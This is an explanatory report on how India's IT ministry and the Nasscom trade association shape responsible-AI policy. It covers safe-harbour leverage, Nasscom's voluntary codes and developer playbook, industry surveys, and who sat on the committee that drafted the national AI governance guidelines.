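# MeitY, Nasscom and the Indian technology industry on responsible AI

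## Who are MeitY and Nasscom, and what does each need from the other?

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes most of the country's artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The National Association of Software and Service Companies (Nasscom) is India's main technology trade association and MeitY's closest industry partner. The two work together on what both call responsible AI, the effort to keep AI systems safe, fair and answerable to the people they affect.

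India has no general law on AI. MeitY relies on an internet statute from 2000, the rules it has made under that statute, and the India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding national framework it published on 5 November 2025. Companies also follow voluntary codes, some of which Nasscom wrote. By late 2026 the government was discussing an AI law, which made it more important to know how far industry had shaped the ministry's policy until then.

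### What MeitY controls

MeitY is responsible for both promoting and regulating the technology industry. *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report to Parliament on the ministry's budget by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives MeitY's own list of its functions. They include promoting IT services and exports and administering the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and other "cyber laws".

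The IT Act covers electronic records, computer crime and the liability of online services. It predates modern AI, but Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, told Parliament in July 2026 that it is technology-neutral and applies to AI, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). MeitY issued the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules, under the Act to set out what online platforms must do about the material they carry. In February 2026 MeitY amended the rules to require labels and traceable metadata on lawful AI-generated content.

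The ministry also has money to give out. Its IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved on 7 March 2024, is a five-year programme with seven parts, including shared computing capacity, public datasets, finance for start-ups and a strand called Safe and Trusted AI. Business Standard put the total outlay at Rs 10,371 crore, or about 104 billion rupees (a crore is ten million). The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recorded spending of Rs 19 crore in the 2024-25 financial year and Rs 257 crore in the first nine months of 2025-26, together less than 3 per cent of the outlay. MeitY said this was because the early phase had been spent setting up institutions, consulting and writing operational guidelines. It asked for Rs 2,000 crore for 2026-27 and received half that amount.

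### Whom Nasscom represents

Nasscom represents an industry large enough that any Indian government would listen to it. *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), by the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, put the annual revenue of technology services at around $265 billion and their share of GDP at nearly 7 percent.

Nasscom is a not-for-profit body whose member companies pay subscriptions. Its members include the big outsourcing firms, software product companies, start-ups and the Indian arms of foreign multinationals. A council of company leaders oversees it and a full-time president runs it. Rajesh Nambiar was president in June 2026 (Free Press Journal, *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution*, 2026). In February 2025 the chair was Sindhu Gangadharan, who was also managing director of SAP Labs, part of the German software company SAP (The Week, 2025).

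The "Indian industry" that Nasscom speaks for includes many foreign-owned businesses. The Week reported that in 2024 India had more than 1,750 global capability centres, offices where multinationals do their own technology work. Because its membership is so broad, Nasscom has to find positions that a large outsourcing firm, a German software company and a ten-person start-up can all accept, and an individual member may well hold a different view.

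The Data Security Council of India (DSCI) is an industry body on data protection and cybersecurity. Nasscom set it up, but it is a separate organisation and publishes under its own name. For example, two days after MeitY released draft changes to the IT Rules on 30 March 2026, DSCI published a summary, *Draft Amendment to the IT (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2026), in which it said the draft would expand platforms' duty to comply with government directions. DSCI's origins in Nasscom are a reason not to treat matching positions from the two as independent.

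### From act to voluntary code

The table ranks the kinds of text by how firmly they bind a company, from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What follows if a company ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | The penalties or liability in the act | IT Act, 2000 |
| Rules | A ministry, using a power in an act | The consequence that the act attaches to a breach | IT Rules, 2021 |
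| Advisory | MeitY | Disputed | MeitY's AI advisory of March 2024 |
| Guidelines | MeitY | No legal penalty | India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 |
| Voluntary code | An industry body | No legal penalty | Nasscom's responsible AI guidelines of 2023 |

The government can change rules faster than it can change an act. PRS Legislative Research, which studies Parliament's work, explains that acts commonly leave detail to rules so that the government can respond quickly, because changing an act requires an amendment in Parliament. For example, MeitY notified the AI-labelling amendment to the rules on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force on 20 February.

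The arguments start with advisories, in which MeitY tells companies what it expects of them under existing law. MeitY issues them routinely. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported one from around the start of December 2026 that calls on platforms to pass government takedown notices on to the users affected. Until 2026, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), no rule expressly tied compliance with advisories to a platform's legal protection, so a platform could contest an advisory or delay complying without a clearly defined penalty. Companies often complied anyway.

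MeitY's draft of 30 March 2026 would close that gap. A new rule 3(4) would require platforms to comply with any written clarification, advisory, direction, code of practice or guideline from the ministry as a condition of keeping their protection. The ministry would have to state the legal basis for each document and keep it consistent with the Act, but no judge would review it beforehand. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics, objected in *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026) that such documents "carry no independent legal authority" and that Parliament never approves them. ThePrint reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, made much the same complaint. In August 2026 an official said that MeitY might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of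 the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). If it does, the third row of the table would move up next to the second, at least for platforms.

The word "guidelines" causes some confusion because the IT Act requires platforms to observe "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 79(2)(c) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*). Under the Act, prescribing something means laying it down in rules. MeitY did not do that with the India AI Governance Guidelines, so they are not binding.

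### Safe harbour as leverage

Safe harbour, the protection at stake in rule 3(4), gives MeitY most of its hold over online platforms. In the IT Act, an intermediary is a service that carries or hosts other people's content, such as a social network or a search engine. Section 79 of the Act exempts it from liability for that content if it meets certain conditions. Under the text set out in Internet Democracy Project's *Section 79 and the IT Rules*, the service must either only provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. It must also observe "due diligence". Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) explains that a service loses the exemption if it aids an unlawful act, or if it leaves unlawful material up after a court order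 or a government notice.

MeitY defines due diligence in the IT Rules, and each duty it adds there becomes another condition of the exemption, without a new vote in Parliament. A company that fails to meet one loses the exemption rather than paying a fixed fine. Prosecutors or private claimants can then try to hold it responsible for what its users posted, under whatever law the posts may have broken. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that potential liability is almost impossible to estimate, so complying with an unwelcome duty will usually look safer than challenging it in court.

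MeitY's leverage over AI companies is much less certain. ANI reported that Prasada, when asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, said it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. A social network that hosts AI-made videos is plainly an intermediary, but a chatbot that composes its own answers is harder to describe as a carrier of other people's content. An outsourcing firm that builds a credit-scoring model for a bank hosts no public content at all, so section 79 gives MeitY no leverage over that work. Many of Nasscom's traditional members make their money from such contracts, so the rules that most alarm Google or Meta may barely affect an Indian services company.

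The government has recently put more pressure on the platforms. In September 2026 it questioned whether Meta qualifies as an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). In November officials told Business Standard that they were considering ending blanket protection for any social media service whose algorithms rank or promote posts. Those talks were preliminary, and the change would need an amendment to the Act. MeitY also has a more direct power under section 69A, which lets the government order platforms to block content on specified grounds, as Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes. Those orders apply to particular items of content, while the safe harbour conditions affect how a platform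 runs from day to day.

### The joint programmes

Nasscom is a lobby group that also runs programmes with MeitY. The best documented is FutureSkills Prime, a training programme. In 2018 Nasscom and the government announced a portal where employees of Nasscom's member companies could retrain in nine emerging technologies. In December 2019 MeitY approved Rs 436 crore over three years for an expanded version, with a target of 412,000 professionals, Business Standard reported. That sum is the budget for the whole programme, not a payment to Nasscom. The programme's website describes it as a scheme that MeitY and Nasscom implement jointly. Learners earn Nasscom certificates and can claim up to Rs 14,500 back from the government.

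The results are less impressive than the headline numbers. By July 2024 about 1.86 million people had signed up and 337,000 had finished a course, according to Lokmat Times (2024). That is 18 per cent of those who enrolled, and it was still below the original target four and a half years after the approval. IANS's *FutureSkills PRIME benefits over 15.78 lakh candidates in IT sector* reported the government's December 2025 announcement that more than 1.578 million candidates had "benefitted". That is a looser measure than completing a course, which may explain part of the increase from 337,000.

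Other joint work is smaller or less well documented. MeitY runs AI centres of excellence with Nasscom, as Prasada told Parliament in 2024. The two also built INDIAai, a national website for AI news and research that opened in May 2020, well before the similarly named IndiaAI Mission. Nasscom's skills council for the IT sector has a more official role. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology lists it among the bodies that align standards and curricula for MeitY's training schemes.

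This work puts Nasscom's staff in regular contact with the officials they lobby. It also gives both sides a reason to avoid quarrelling in public, so outsiders find it harder to see where Nasscom disagrees with the ministry.

### What each side wants

MeitY is short of technical knowledge, as it has told Parliament. When asked what was holding back its research scheme, the ministry cited a lack of early support from industry in sharing expertise and in testing and commercialising new technology. It now gives priority to projects that involve companies from the start. Its technical bodies are also short of staff. CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents, described an "urgent need" for staff, and the government's testing and certification directorate has lost many people to retirement. A ministry in this position will turn to companies to learn what an AI developer can feasibly do.

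An association also saves the ministry from consulting thousands of firms one at a time. Little of that consultation happens in public. When MeitY invited comments on its draft rules in March 2026, it promised not to disclose submissions "to anyone at any stage", ThePrint reported. Outsiders therefore learn what a company or association asked for only if someone discloses it or a journalist finds out.

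Industry wants access to officials, public money and predictable rules. All three appear in Nasscom's requests for the 2027-28 national budget, which Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026) reported on 23 November 2026. The main request is for an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme" that would initially run for three years. Nasscom argues that generative AI, and AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, are changing what clients will pay for, so companies must invest in new products and retrain staff while still serving existing contracts. The scheme would help them develop services that earn licence, subscription, usage-based or outcome-linked revenue, and would tie training to supervised work on live projects. Nasscom also recommended shared technical facilities for smaller firms.

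Nasscom also proposed that MeitY and the finance ministry design the scheme's funding and implementation "with industry", so it was asking for both a subsidy and a part in writing its terms. Elsewhere in the list, it asked the government to give global capability centres more tax certainty and to let employees who receive shares in unlisted companies pay tax on them later.

Some of Nasscom's earlier requests have appeared in government budgets. In its *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2025) that February, Nasscom told members that several budget measures, including a proposed fund for deep-technology start-ups, were in line with its recommendations. In January 2026 it asked the government to halve the 20 per cent deposit that companies must pay while they appeal a tax demand, according to India TV (2026). The next budget cut the deposit to 10 per cent, and Nasscom welcomed it in a response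 included in Electronics Buzz's *Union Budget 2026 Spurs India's Tech Leap* (2026). The cut matched Nasscom's request, but a measure that helps taxpayers across the economy probably had other advocates, so the timing doesn't show how much of the change was due to Nasscom.

### Other industry voices

Other industry bodies besides Nasscom also make requests of MeitY, and they sometimes ask for a larger government role. In its proposals for the 2026-27 budget, the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), which represents businesses in every sector, called for a dedicated AI safety and standards authority under MeitY. CII's *A Blueprint for Responsible, Resilient Growth* sets out the idea.

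MAIT, the hardware makers' association, cares most about factories, components and import policy. Its members have more direct subsidy to lose than software companies do. MeitY's 2026-27 budget allocates Rs 1,527 crore for production-linked manufacturing incentives and Rs 720 crore for promoting electronics and hardware manufacturing, compared with Rs 90 crore for promoting IT and IT-enabled services.

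The iSPIRT Foundation, a volunteer-run think tank, speaks for Indian software product companies. These companies own and sell their software, while services firms bill for work on clients' systems, so product companies have more to gain from policies that favour home-grown products. The difference between the two may be shrinking, since the scheme Nasscom wants would push services firms towards selling licences and subscriptions.

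Global technology companies often belong to Nasscom and also lobby directly or through international associations. Those that run large platforms have the most to lose from changes to safe harbour. Start-up founders tend to speak for themselves. A small company has no compliance department, so a duty that Google can handle may delay the small company's product by months. Cheap computing from the IndiaAI Mission is also worth far more to a small company than to Google.

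## What do Nasscom's guidelines and developer playbook ask of companies?

In October 2022, Nasscom opened a Responsible AI Hub and released a Resource Kit that companies could use to check their own systems. Its partners included Fractal Analytics, Microsoft, Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services and IBM Research, according to Gupta, in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*. Nasscom then released two voluntary codes: guidelines on generative AI in June 2023, which set out duties in general terms, and a developer playbook in November 2024, which is closer to a checklist.

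### The generative AI guidelines of June 2023

Nasscom released the guidelines on 5 June 2023. MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) reported that India was not preparing an AI law at the time and that the government intended to deal with AI through a planned Digital India Act.

Law.asia's *Nasscom releases guidelines to define AI frameworks* quotes Nasscom's definition of generative AI, which covers technology that produces pictures, writing, sound, video or a mixture of these. Software that scores loan applications or flags suspicious payments falls outside the definition because it doesn't produce such content. The harms Nasscom listed include misinformation, intellectual property infringement and loss of data privacy, according to MediaNama. Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI* adds plagiarism in academic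 research.

Nasscom's guidelines set obligations for researchers, developers and users. Communications Today reported that researchers and developers should assess risks comprehensively and keep internal oversight of a system throughout its life. A Business Standard editorial also listed public disclosure of the data and algorithm sources behind a model. Frontline described further measures, including ethical reviews, work to reduce bias, thorough validation and continued monitoring after release. Nasscom asked all three groups for reasonable caution, foresight, transparency and accountability, although a person who only types prompts into a finished product can do much less about its risks than the company that built it.

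Nasscom said it had consulted the technology industry, AI researchers and practitioners, academics and civil society. It wanted the guidelines to give these groups a common understanding of their obligations and to build trust in generative AI. Frontline noted that the guidelines were not an operational manual and that Nasscom planned future editions. Nasscom also promised more specific guidance for particular uses. In June 2023, a company that wanted to follow the advice to assess risks had to look elsewhere for instructions.

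### The developer playbook of November 2024

Much of the missing detail came from Shekhar and Mithal (2024), in *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*. Raj Shekhar led responsible AI work at Nasscom, and Vibhav Mithal was an associate partner at the law firm Anand and Anand. They divided the playbook into three guides, one for each type of system:

- A discriminative model sorts data into classes or predicts an outcome, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent.
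- A generative model produces text, images, audio or video.
- An AI application is software built on either kind of model, or on both.

Each guide covers four stages of a system's life: conception; data collection and use; design, development and testing; and deployment, monitoring and maintenance. Shekhar and Mithal list risks at each stage and, for each risk, give "risk mitigation prompts", which are things for the developer to do or check. For example, one risk at the data stage is a security breach. Here they prompt the developer to check the company's security measures, ask an expert whether those measures count as reasonable safeguards, and find out whether the law requires the company to notify the authorities of a breach.

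The guides for discriminative models and for applications each list 14 risks, while the one for generative models lists 12. It leaves out outputs that nobody can explain to a user and models whose workings an auditor cannot interpret. Shekhar and Mithal don't give a reason, though large generative models are notoriously hard to explain. The guide for applications includes both risks. The guides therefore prompt a small company that builds a product on someone else's generative model to consider whether it can explain the results, but don't prompt the company that trained the model to do so.

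The preface also makes allowances for model makers. Developers who release open-source models may be unable to monitor what others do with them, so the prompts on monitoring may not apply. Makers of general-purpose models may not have to adapt them to local languages and laws, because they cannot foresee every use. Both allowances are reasonable on engineering grounds, but they leave more of the monitoring and adaptation to whoever builds the final product.

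### A customer-service chatbot, stage by stage

Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot to answer an online shop's customers about deliveries and refunds, using a language model rented from a larger company. The start-up would use the guide for AI applications. The table shows one risk at each stage. The examples of what might go wrong are illustrative, but the mitigations and records come from the playbook.

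| Stage | What might go wrong | Mitigation | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | The chatbot answers well in English and badly in Tamil | Define its purpose and where it will operate, study the model's known limits, choose performance measures and error types | Statement of purpose and an evaluation plan |
| Data | Old support chats contain customers' names and phone numbers | Find out whether the law requires consent, obtain it if so, and remove identifying details where possible | Details of data used without consent under a legal exemption; a note of any deletion the company cannot carry out |
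| Design and testing | The chatbot invents a refund policy | Validate its output, stress-test it, have people try to break it, and build in a way to shut it off | Test results, for internal risk assessors or outside auditors |
| Deployment | Wrong answers reach thousands of customers before anyone notices | Release it to a small group first, tell customers they are dealing with AI, accept complaints, prepare to withdraw it | Monitoring results and a published list of known limitations |

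The prompts on personal data are the most exact because they follow a statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023. When the start-up needs consent, its notice should state what data it collects, how and why it collects the data, how it will use the data, how a customer can withdraw consent, and how to complain to the company or the data protection board. If the start-up later wants to train a second product on the same chats, it must ask for consent again.

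The prompts on the invented refund policy are much looser. The start-up should have measures to deal with "inaccurate or unreliable outputs", but Shekhar and Mithal leave it to decide how many wrong answers are too many and how much testing is enough. They say that none of the prompts should be read in an "absolute or rigid manner", which lets a ten-person company scale the work down to fit its resources. A careless company could also do very little and still say that it follows the playbook.

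### How the two codes compare

The 2023 guidelines cover anyone who researches, builds or uses generative AI, whatever their size or location. The playbook is only for developers, but Shekhar and Mithal use that term to include data handlers, software engineers and people who deploy or monitor a system. The playbook also covers non-generative AI, which makes it relevant to an outsourcing firm that builds a credit-scoring model for a bank. The guidelines would miss that firm's work.

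The playbook is also more closely tied to Indian law than Nasscom's 2023 guidelines, which link to principles from UNESCO, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and NITI Aayog. Parliament passed the data protection act about two months after Nasscom published the guidelines. Shekhar and Mithal wrote the playbook later and could build its data prompts around the act. They also tell developers to check their sector regulator's standards. Where a prompt repeats a duty in the act, companies must comply with it once the provision is in force.

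For practical help, the playbook refers developers to outside material. Some of it comes from public bodies such as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, and much of it comes from Microsoft, IBM, Google, Meta and Amazon Web Services. An Indian start-up that follows these references will therefore often be working to standards set by its own suppliers.

Neither code sets a penalty, requires an independent audit or makes a company report to a regulator. The playbook suggests that application developers create "an appropriate audit mechanism" and repeatedly tells them to keep results for outside auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to appoint an auditor. It has no register of companies that have adopted it. Shekhar and Mithal state that the playbook is not an accountability framework. If the chatbot misleads a customer, the playbook doesn't settle whether the shop, the start-up or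 the supplier of the model should be held responsible.

### The case for voluntary codes, and the doubts

Nasscom argues in the playbook that safety needs vary with the product and setting, so developers should choose the measures that fit. In 2023, it also argued that agreed norms would help companies build trust in the technology.

Amlan Mohanty, a technology lawyer who used to lead public policy for Google in India, made a fuller case for voluntary codes in a 2025 paper for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. He argued that they draw on industry's expertise, can change as the technology does, and show the government where binding rules are needed. He interviewed more than a dozen experts, whom he did not name. The prevailing view in industry was that companies should generally regulate themselves, with specific rules for high-risk uses where existing law falls short. Some executives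 would join only new schemes that were purely voluntary and unenforceable. Mohanty disclosed that he consults for organisations that could benefit from the paper's findings.

The civil-society groups in Mohanty's paper thought self-regulation was self-serving and unlikely to change harmful behaviour when nobody holds companies to account. Many accepted that it had some use alongside binding rules. After India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Amnesty International similarly argued that voluntary pledges and industry standards are no substitute for enforceable regulation, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

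MediaNama wondered in 2023 how, "if at all", anyone would implement the guidelines. Anivar Aravind, a public-interest technologist in Bengaluru, told Frontline that they were a good step but that their rollout needed more attention, because India's limited datasets raise the risk of bias.

Mohanty shares some of this doubt. He concluded that self-regulation is unlikely to work without incentives, and suggested that the government make voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts or grants under the IndiaAI Mission. He also wanted companies to publish transparency reports and seek independent certification. Nasscom's codes offer no such incentives, and Nasscom could not create most of them by itself, because MeitY and other departments control contracts and grants.

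### Are companies following them?

The best available numbers come from Nasscom's own surveys, which measure responsible AI practices in general, not just use of the two codes. For Nasscom's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023), 535 senior executives rated their companies in October and November 2023 as having mature practices, formal steps under way, basic awareness without a formal strategy, or no practices. Nasscom recruited them through an open call online and in person at its own events, which probably favoured companies already interested in the subject. It did not report checking their answers against any documents.

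Nasscom repeated the exercise in October and November 2025 with 574 executives, New Kerala reported. The 2025 figures in the table come from The Tribune.

| Share of companies | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature practices, all companies | about 30% | 30% |
| Formal steps under way, all companies | about 30% | 45% |
| Mature practices, large companies | 43% | 46% |
| Mature practices, small and medium-sized companies | 28% | 20% |
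| Mature practices, start-ups | 19% | 16% |
| Mature practices, banking, finance and insurance | 38% | 35% |
| Mature practices, healthcare | 21% | 18% |

According to New Kerala, the study showed a clear improvement since 2023. The improvement was in the share of companies that have started formal work, which rose by about half. The share with mature practices hardly changed overall, and it fell among smaller companies and start-ups. Those falls may be due to chance, since the 2023 survey included only 64 small and medium-sized companies and neither sample was random. Still, the playbook came out between the surveys, and if start-ups had widely adopted it, one might expect their share with mature practices to have risen.

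Neither result measures how many companies use the guidelines or the playbook. Nasscom based some of its 2023 questions on the Resource Kit and the guidelines, but the published results don't include the number of companies that had adopted either. A bank could have excellent controls because its regulator requires them, without ever having used Nasscom's documents.

The surveys are more useful on the barriers companies face. In 2023 a third of executives named a lack of high-quality data as the biggest barrier, 26 per cent named a shortage of skilled people and about 23 per cent named regulatory uncertainty. Start-ups most often named the shortage of skilled people, which a longer checklist won't fix. In 2025 the most common risk in the survey was hallucinations, or false output that an AI system presents as fact, as in the chatbot's refund problem. Analytics India Magazine says 56 per cent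 of respondents reported them.

### MeitY's part

MeitY supported this work from the start. OpenGov Asia reported that Abhishek Singh, then head of MeitY's National e-Governance Division, launched the hub and Resource Kit in 2022. The kit is on INDIAai, MeitY and Nasscom's joint website, which has a government web address.

Singh, by then an additional secretary at MeitY and chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, wrote the playbook's foreword. He called the need for voluntary adherence to responsible AI principles "critical" and said such a commitment prepares industry for "evolving regulations". He also wrote that the playbook was in line with the mission's Safe and Trusted AI strand. When Nasscom (2024) announced the launch on 29 November, its press release quoted Singh only from the foreword.

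The same press release declared a "shared commitment of the Government of India and Nasscom" to a unified industry framework for AI risk, a phrase taken from the playbook's preface. The visible support for this claim is Singh's foreword and the reference to the IndiaAI Mission. Neither the press release nor the playbook cites a joint agreement or a formal endorsement by the ministry. Singh credited the playbook to Nasscom, with support from Anand and Anand.

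Nasscom also said that government experts were among those who reviewed and validated the text. The playbook names nearly 60 people who gave feedback, and none is listed as a MeitY official. The closest to central government is Sundar Narayanan, a member of a Department of Telecommunications working group on a standard for AI robustness. Most of the others worked for companies, including Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Microsoft, Flipkart and Amazon Web Services, which had two policy staff on the list. Two research groups, the Centre for Internet and Society and the Takshashila Institution, had one person each. MeitY officials may have commented without being named, but nothing in the playbook or the press release shows that they did.

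Three weeks after the launch, Prasada told Parliament in a written answer, MeitY's *Voluntary Guidelines and Ethical Standards for Organisations Involved in AI* (2024), that the government wanted to encourage organisations to follow good practices voluntarily. He had been asked whether the government was developing voluntary guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI, and the only current work on them he mentioned was by Nasscom and others in industry, who he said were "working on voluntary guidelines". The answer is good evidence that MeitY was content for industry to write the guidance, but it doesn't name the playbook or show that the ministry helped to write it.

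### Human rights and AI agents in 2026

In June 2026 Nasscom held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi with the B-Tech Project of the UN human rights office, which works on technology companies' responsibilities. Both called for AI governance to move from principles to practice, according to Ten News' *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). The UN side wanted companies to build human rights due diligence into every stage of AI development. Under the UN's guiding principles for business, that means companies identify harm to people, prevent or reduce it, and account for what they did. Participants from industry, government, academia and civil society discussed audits, impact assessments and accessible ways to complain, most of which already appear in some form in the playbook. Nasscom stressed that the rules must be "workable on the ground" in countries with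 fewer resources. The published statement included no new commitments by companies.

On 30 October 2026, DSCI released a guide to liability for AI agents, addressing the question of accountability that the playbook had set aside. The month before, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) had reported that incidents involving agents had revived debate over binding oversight in India. The guide proposed no new standards. It explained how existing legal doctrines apply when several companies supply parts of one system, and DSCI described it as a discussion paper that it would update with industry comments, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026).

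DSCI spreads responsibility across the organisation that uses an AI agent, the firms that integrate it, product companies, and the suppliers of tools, cloud services and models. Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) reported that DSCI called an either/or choice between the user and a supplier "legally flawed". How much each party bears depends heavily on who hosts and controls the system. An enterprise that owns the infrastructure and controls the agent's decisions would probably bear most of the liability, while other arrangements spread it along the supply chain.

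Suppose the shop's chatbot could issue refunds by itself. If the shop ran it on its own servers and controlled what it could decide, DSCI's approach would place liability for a mistaken refund mainly on the shop. If the start-up hosted it and a third company supplied the model, they could share the liability. The first result would suit many of Nasscom's members, who sell and integrate systems that their clients run. DSCI's reading does not bind courts, so the shop and the start-up would still need to settle liability in their contract.

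## Which industry voices sit on the committees behind MeitY's AI policy?

The India AI Governance Guidelines took two years and three committees to produce. Several people served on more than one committee, including Debjani Ghosh, who was president of Nasscom when the work began.

### From advisory group to guidelines

In 2023 the government set up an AI advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science. Its members came from academia, industry and government, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed, over 100 suggestions received* (2025). On 9 November 2023 MeitY formed a subcommittee to find gaps and recommend a framework for governing AI. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired it, according to *Advisory Activities*, a list of his outside posts from the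 university's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). Ghosh and iSPIRT co-founder Sharad Sharma also served on it.

Carnegie India noted in November 2024 that the subcommittee had drafted a report that the government had not yet published. MeitY released the report for comment on 6 January 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, the subcommittee proposed a government group to coordinate AI policy, a technical advisory body, a database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments by industry. The final guidelines included all four in some form.

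Official counts of the public response differ widely. Prasada told Parliament on 19 March 2025 that MeitY had received more than 100 suggestions, Storyboard18 reported. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* reports more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. The two figures may count different things. Neither came with a breakdown, so nobody outside the ministry can tell how much of the response came from industry.

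In July 2025 MeitY convened a drafting committee to review the comments and write the final text, which it published on 5 November 2025. Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma moved from the subcommittee to the new committee, and Ravindran again served as chair.

### Who wrote the guidelines

The drafting committee had eleven members. The posts in the table come from the guidelines and the press release MeitY (2025) issued the same day.

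| Member | Post | Type of member |
|---|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran (chair) | Professor, IIT Madras | Academic |
| Abhishek Singh | Additional secretary, MeitY, and head of the IndiaAI Mission | Official |
| Kavita Bhatia | Scientist, MeitY, and chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission | Official |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | Scientist, MeitY | Official |
| Avinash Agarwal | Deputy director general, Department of Telecommunications | Official |
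| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | Manager, IndiaAI Mission | Official |
| Debjani Ghosh | Distinguished fellow, NITI Aayog | Former president of Nasscom |
| Amlan Mohanty | Non-resident fellow, NITI Aayog | Technology lawyer, formerly at Google |
| Kalika Bali | Senior principal researcher, Microsoft Research India | Employee of a technology company |
| Rahul Matthan | Partner, Trilegal | Lawyer at a commercial firm |
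| Sharad Sharma | Co-founder, iSPIRT | Head of a software-product think tank |

Six members were officials or academics, and the other five had some tie to industry. Bali's was the most direct, since she worked for Microsoft, which sells AI. The press release mentions her Microsoft post, but the guidelines she helped write list her only as an adviser to the IndiaAI Mission on safe and trusted AI.

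Sharma's iSPIRT represents software product companies. Matthan has a looser tie to industry. Commercial law firms like his advise businesses affected by regulation, but MeitY listed him under his firm, not as anyone's representative. Mohanty, who wrote the 2025 paper on self-regulation, had left Google but still consulted for organisations with an interest in the subject.

Ghosh was president of Nasscom from 2018 until late 2024, so she ran the association when MeitY formed the subcommittee. She had moved to NITI Aayog by the time she joined the drafting committee, which had no Nasscom representative. She would have known Nasscom's positions as well as anyone, but MeitY has not published minutes or drafts that show what she or any other member argued for.

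No member came from a civil-society group, trade union or consumer organisation. The large outsourcing firms also had no seat, nor did the financial and competition regulators, which would have to enforce much of the framework.

Outside groups could only send comments, and the eleven members decided which to act on. Access Now's *Comments on the AI Governance Guidelines Development Report* (2025) called for a proactive approach to governance. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) sent recommendations meant to keep India's approach inclusive, transparent and anchored in the constitution. IT for Change, a Bengaluru-based group, asked for a human rights approach to developing and using AI, and pointed to the EU's requirement to disclose deepfakes as a model.

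### What the guidelines contain

The committee began with seven principles, which it called sutras: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. It adapted them from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. Ravindran had also served on the RBI committee. Innovation over restraint, the principle that most influences the tone, means that, other things being equal, policymakers should prefer responsible innovation to caution.

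The committee generally favours regulating uses of AI through existing laws and regulators, rather than regulating the underlying technology. For example, it wrote that the IT Act and the criminal code already cover deepfakes that impersonate someone, and that the data protection act covers training a model on personal data without consent. It advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

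The committee also found gaps in the law and called for an urgent review. One of its examples was the act that bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because someone could misuse an AI model that reads medical scans for this purpose. More important for Nasscom's members, the committee wanted MeitY to amend the IT Act to settle who counts as a developer, a deployer or an intermediary. It thought safe harbour would probably not protect many AI systems that generate or modify content.

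The committee recommended that companies adopt voluntary codes, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain about harm. It suggested rewarding firms that do so with access to regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials with some legal immunity), government certification, technical help and venture capital. It cited Nasscom's developer playbook as its example of voluntary responsible AI principles.

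### How the text compares with Nasscom's requests

Nasscom summarised its comments on the January 2025 report in its March newsletter to members. It complained that the report was out of date because the subcommittee had apparently finished it in early 2024. Nasscom's president was on the subcommittee at the time. Nasscom asked MeitY to support innovation while reducing "real and observable harms", and to avoid prescriptive frameworks. It also commented on the incident database, voluntary commitments and copyright.

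Two days after the final text came out, Nasscom said the guidelines put into practice a model that industry, "led by Nasscom", had consistently proposed (The Week, *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom*, 2025). The table compares Nasscom's positions, taken from the newsletter and this statement, with the committee's text.

| Issue | Nasscom's position | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
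| A new AI law | Use existing statutes and amend them where there are real gaps before considering a general law | No separate law at this stage; targeted amendments; new laws possible in the long term |
| Voluntary measures | Avoid prescriptive frameworks and rely on voluntary measures | Voluntary measures first, some of which may later become mandatory |
| Liability | Graded liability | Liability graded by a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took |
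| Incident reporting | A system that does not punish those who report | A national database, with confidential reporting and no threat of penalties |

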